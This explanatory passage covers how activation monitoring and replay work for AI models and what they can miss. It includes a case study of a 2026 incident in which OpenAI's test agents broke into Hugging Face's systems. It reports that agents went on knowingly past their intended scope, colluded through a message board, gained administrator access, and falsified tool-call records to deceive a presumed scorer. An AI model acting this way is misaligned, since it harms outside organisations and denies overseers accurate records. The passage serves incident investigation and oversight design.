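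In ordinary attention, the keys and values computed at token 40 are still in the cache at token 4,000. Some 2026 models keep much less. In most of Kimi K3's layers, for example, each new token overwrites a fixed-size state.

A simple rule shows what this loses:

*new state = half of the old state + new input*

If the state starts at 0 and the inputs are 4 and then 2, it ends at 4. If the inputs are 2 and then 3, it also ends at 4. Someone who sees only the final state can't tell which inputs produced it. Kimi K3's rule is more complicated and its state is far larger, but a later state still doesn't contain a separate record of what the model computed at each token.

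According to LMSYS, the server can't run the state backwards to an earlier token. It does save checkpoints after each chunk of a long prompt and at set intervals during the answer. To rebuild the state at token 9,000 from a checkpoint at token 8,192, the server would reprocess the 808 tokens in between. But the checkpoints are meant to save work when another request begins with the same text. The server keeps only a few and deletes those that no request has used recently, so an investigator who arrives three days later shouldn't expect to find one.

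Kimi K3 also computes activations for text that never becomes part of an answer. It checks a small draft model's guesses at eight positions at once, and in ordinary chat it typically rejects about five of them. A monitor that scored all eight could raise an alarm at a rejected token that appears in no log, so nobody could reproduce the alarm from the saved text. The monitor should either wait until the server has accepted a token or save the rejected ones.

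### Recomputing activations afterwards

In the earlier example, an agent deleted a user's files on Monday and the user reported it on Thursday, after the activations were gone. If the operator still has the text and the same model, it can recover the activations by replaying the text through the model, then apply any probe to them, including one that didn't exist on Monday.

Replay requires the exact tokens, weights and settings of the original run. The text alone may not be enough, because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might generate "backups" as two tokens, "back" and "ups", while the tokenizer turns the stored word into one. The operator doesn't need to save the random numbers used to choose each token, because the stored tokens already include the results.

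The recomputed activations are only approximately equal to the originals. In the 32-bit format, Khatri found that changing the batch size typically moved the activations within an answer by less than a millionth of their length. The bfloat16 differences described earlier are much larger but still rarely change a probe's classification of identical text. Both runs in these comparisons generated answers one token at a time, but a replay usually processes the whole stored text at once, which also changes the order of the calculations. An operator can measure the effect by recording a few hundred requests live, replaying them, and comparing the scores.

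Any of the following can prevent a replay or make it misleading:

| What the operator lacks | Effect on the replay |
|---|---|
| Part of the text, such as hidden instructions | Activations before the gap are still right, but all later ones may be wrong |
| The original text, because someone edited it | The model processes words it never saw, and nothing in the activations reveals this |
| The weights, because the company retired the model | A newer version produces its own activations, which may differ greatly |
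| A setting, such as the number format or any steering in use | The difference may be much larger than rounding |
| An image the model received | The model can't process what it saw, even if the log contains a caption |
| The result of a tool call | Running the tool again may give a different result |

Tool results are easy to overlook. If an agent lists a folder on Monday and then deletes its contents, listing the folder again on Thursday will show that it is empty, but the agent's decision may have depended on a file name in the original list.

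During long tasks, the text can outgrow what the model can process at once, so agent software often replaces older text with a summary. The operator then needs to know which text the model received at each step, because replaying the full history would include passages that had already been removed.

Replay can also produce a false record without anyone tampering. When the engineers first tried to rebuild Kimi K3's state, the rebuilt state drifted from the original unnoticed. According to LMSYS, the corrected version repeats the original calculation in the same order and reuses one of its stored intermediate values, so the rebuilt state matches the original bit for bit.

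### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

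OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

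### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had focused them on internal coding work and given less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. It had also turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

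However, OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the agents had done, and its report doesn't give the same monitor's false alarm rate. METR didn't check the claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool warned OpenAI about unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert, on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

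OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its rules. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are now supposed to pause the activity. The pause rule addresses the June failure more directly than a better detector would, because staff had already identified the source then.

The incident doesn't show whether a probe on the models' activations would have done better, because neither report describes one running. Kramár and colleagues found that determined attackers can still defeat probes, so a probe would not have guaranteed detection.

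### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those times and checked its method against the exact times of 20 actions that OpenAI retrieved. Without the reconstructed times, it would have been hard to tell which agent made a discovery and which ones copied it.

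The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that contained known signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger set, selected by searching for any use of the main message board. METR says the later material led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Searching for known signs of an attack helps investigators reconstruct that attack, but it can miss agents that did something nobody thought to search for.

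METR estimated how much was missing from its transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting, so METR puts its coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%. A sample of 100 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty, but it is still much better than assuming the records are complete. An operator can check internal monitoring the same way, by picking requests at random from the ordinary logs and counting how many have a score for every token.

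No small team could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The copies made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR wasn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied about the transcripts.

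### False results in the transcripts

Some of the transcripts contained false information. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record to deceive one.

METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that agents had falsified the record of a tool call. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. The true number is probably higher than 96 because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways.

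OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if METR's transcripts came from a different log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR gives a count and a specific example, so an investigator should treat the tool results in these transcripts as possibly false.

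The false results would probably not have made a replay inaccurate, because a replay depends on what the agent read. According to METR, the agents couldn't see any output that was missing from the transcript, so a false entry misrepresented what the computer had done but still showed what the agent had read. Deleting or rewriting earlier text would be more damaging. METR found that agents tried to do this, but it saw no case where they succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period it studied.

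Agents could also have altered the message board. They had administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but can't rule it out. The practical remedy is to copy records continuously to storage that the monitored system can't reach.

Records held by another organisation are useful for the same reason. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Matching these records connected the two investigations.

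### Whether anyone examined the activations

Neither report mentions anyone examining the models' internal activations, during the incident or afterwards. In a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the activations, but neither report includes results from such an examination.

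The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain the model after the break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave if they changed part of its situation.

Encryption doesn't destroy the weights, so OpenAI could still replay the transcripts if it restored the model in a secure environment without tools or network access. This would be a large but feasible job. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, they would contain 6.5 billion tokens. At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached with a trillion-parameter model, one server with eight graphics processors would need five to six days. Very long texts would slow the processing, and OpenAI's model may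 be larger. Investigators could start with the tokens just before each agent joined the attack, although the model would still have to process the text before them.
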